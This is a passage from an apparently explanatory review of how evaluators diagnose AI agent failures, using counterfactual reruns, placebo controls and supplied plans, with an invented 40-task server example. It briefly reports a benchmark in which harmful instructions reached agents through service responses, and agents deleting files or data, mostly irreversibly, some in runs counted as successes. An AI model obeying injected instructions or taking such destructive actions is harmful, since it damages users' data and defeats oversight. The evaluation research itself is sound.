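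The most common apparent cause of failure may also reflect the benchmark's design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety test in which agents encounter harmful instructions. About 85 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service. But 85 per cent of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the figure isn't evidence that this route was more dangerous.

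They argue that showing what caused a failure requires an experiment. The evaluator restores the run to an earlier moment, changes only the suspected cause and lets the same agent continue. Ma and colleagues did something similar by editing an agent's instructions or plan at a suspected mistake and rerunning the task from there. Between 18 and 28 per cent of failed attempts on two sets of tasks then succeeded. Sometimes several different changes could each repair the same failure, so a failure may not have a single cause.

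A rerun can also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used a placebo to control for this in a study of 62 failures in simulated office work, such as issuing refunds. A diagnosing model read each failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent continued five times from there. The researchers also restarted the agent five times from the same point with its *original* action, and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the replacement. When they restarted the agent at random steps without changing anything, it succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Without a placebo, an evaluator could have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

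After this correction, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant. In one run, seven models rewrote an e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three attempts, compared with none. A successful repair shows where someone could still rescue the run, which may be well after the original mistake.

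Restoring the earlier moment exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved like one another, but when tools failed 20 per cent of the time, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. This happened because the saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. An evaluator who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the fault.

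### Giving the agent a plan

An evaluator interested in planning can make a more specific change by supplying the plan, as Sinha and colleagues did to test execution alone. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *τ²-Bench* on 114 telephone-support tasks. The agent had to guide a simulated customer, who controlled the phone, in changing its settings. In one condition, they gave the agent the full list of actions that would solve the problem. In another, they removed the customer and let the agent control everything.

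Both kinds of help improved the results of the two models tested, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Removing the customer raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25, so communication was a large obstacle. The list of actions helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. But each comparison changed more than one thing. Without a customer, the agent also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success. An agent that already had the list did worse when it also received a more detailed guide to the procedure, perhaps because the extra text confused it.

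### An invented example with 40 tasks

The following example is invented. An agent has to move programs between three servers with limited space until each program is on the right one. There are 40 tasks of equal length. In 20 of them, the agent must make a conflict move, such as taking a program off the server where it has to finish. The evaluator gives the agent the same tasks under three conditions:

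| Help given | Solved without conflict move (of 20) | Solved with conflict move (of 20) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Full plan at the start | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| One step of the plan at a time, with the current state restated | at least 14 | at least 14 | 34 |

The minimums in the last row follow from the total. At most 20 of the 34 solved tasks can be of one kind, so at least 14 must be of the other.

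The first row looks like a planning failure. The agent solves half the direct tasks but only a tenth of those with a conflict move, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2 per cent of the time. This weakens any explanation that applies equally to both kinds of task, such as a faulty connection to the servers. But as with Goel and Grafman's patients, poor self-control could produce the same gap as poor look-ahead. The agent may also lose track of where the programs are, which could cause more failures when one of them is temporarily in the wrong place.

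The agent solved only one more task when it was given the plan, so finding the plan was probably not the main obstacle. The gap between the two kinds of task also remained, even though the plan contained every conflict move. The agent must have had some other difficulty, such as keeping its place in the plan or remembering the state of the servers. It may also have ignored the plan, so the evaluator should check the log to see where the agent first departed from it.

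Forty tasks are too few to conclude that the plan made no difference. If the two sets of attempts were independent, the true benefit could be as large as nine tasks. The evaluator should also compare the results task by task, since a rise from 12 to 13 successes might consist of six new successes and five new failures.

The agent succeeded 21 more times in the third condition than in the second. It can evidently carry out most individual moves, including conflict moves, when it knows what to do next and where everything is, so missing permissions or an inability to use the tools probably did not cause most of the failures. Most likely, the agent had trouble carrying a plan through a long run.

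The results therefore don't show whether the agent can plan. It had to find its own moves only in the first condition, where trouble with execution could have hidden whether its plan was good. It might fail at both planning and execution, in which case supplying the plan would solve only one of its problems.

The evaluator also can't tell which part of the help in the third condition worked, because several things changed together. The agent no longer had to keep its place in the plan or work out the current state. Restating the state also meant that the agent didn't need the earlier log, so it had much less text to read. And it may have done more reasoning in total, because it answered separately at every step. Further conditions could separate these possibilities:

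| Extra condition | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| State restated before each move, no plan | The agent can find the moves when it knows where everything is |
| Full plan at the start, state restated before each move | The agent had lost track of the state |
| One step at a time, state not restated | The agent had lost its place in the plan |
| Full plan at the start, log shortened but state not restated | The long text was causing mistakes |

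The evaluator should also repeat the successful third condition with the full log included, or with irrelevant text of the same length. If success stays near 34, the shorter text didn't cause the improvement. A second round without help would show how much the original result of 12 varies by chance.

A different set of results would have pointed to a planning failure. Suppose the agent had solved 33 tasks when given the full plan, 17 that had no conflict move and 16 that had one, but only 13 when the evaluator restated the state and supplied no plan. The agent could then execute a long plan, but knowing the state wouldn't be enough for it to find one. The nearly complete recovery on conflict-move tasks would be especially strong evidence that planning was the problem.

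Even then, the plan might have helped by revealing a fact the agent didn't know, such as how much space each program needs. The evaluator could check this by supplying the same facts without the order of moves. To tell poor look-ahead from poor self-control, the evaluator could question the agent before it moves, as an examiner could with a patient.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

An evaluator who looked only at the first row might decide that the agent can't plan. The developer could then spend months training it on planning problems when a short program that displays the state of the servers might have been enough. A company might reject the agent for work it could do with that display. The mistake would also undermine any safety argument based on the agent being unable to plan.

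Sometimes poor planning does cause the failure, but a tool can correct it. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a robot's instructions into formal conditions and a planning program finds the actions. The full system solved 133 of 150 tasks. Without the planning program it solved only 47, and just one of those was a task that the full system had failed. The full system's failures came from misinterpreting the instructions or the scene. An evaluator could correctly conclude that the language model planned poorly on these tasks, but not that a robot using it couldn't do them.

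The 34 successes don't show that the agent can handle long tasks by itself, because the evaluator had worked out every move in advance. The 12 successes in the first row are a better guide to how the agent would do on a new task without such a plan. This help can be easy to overlook, because it may come as a detailed checklist or from an engineer who divides a project into small jobs before the agent sees it.

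Canale and Soulis let their diagnosing model change only one action, and their software removed any free-text explanation before the agent continued. Without these limits, the model could have given the agent a complete plan, and the score would have measured how well the agent followed it.

Overrating an agent is most dangerous when its actions are permanent. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, such as deleting files or data, and 75 per cent were irreversible. Some occurred in runs that counted as successes. A second model acting as supervisor may not be enough, even if it is good at explaining failures. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45 percentage points when it read complete failed runs, but by 31 points when it intervened during the same runs without knowing how they would end.
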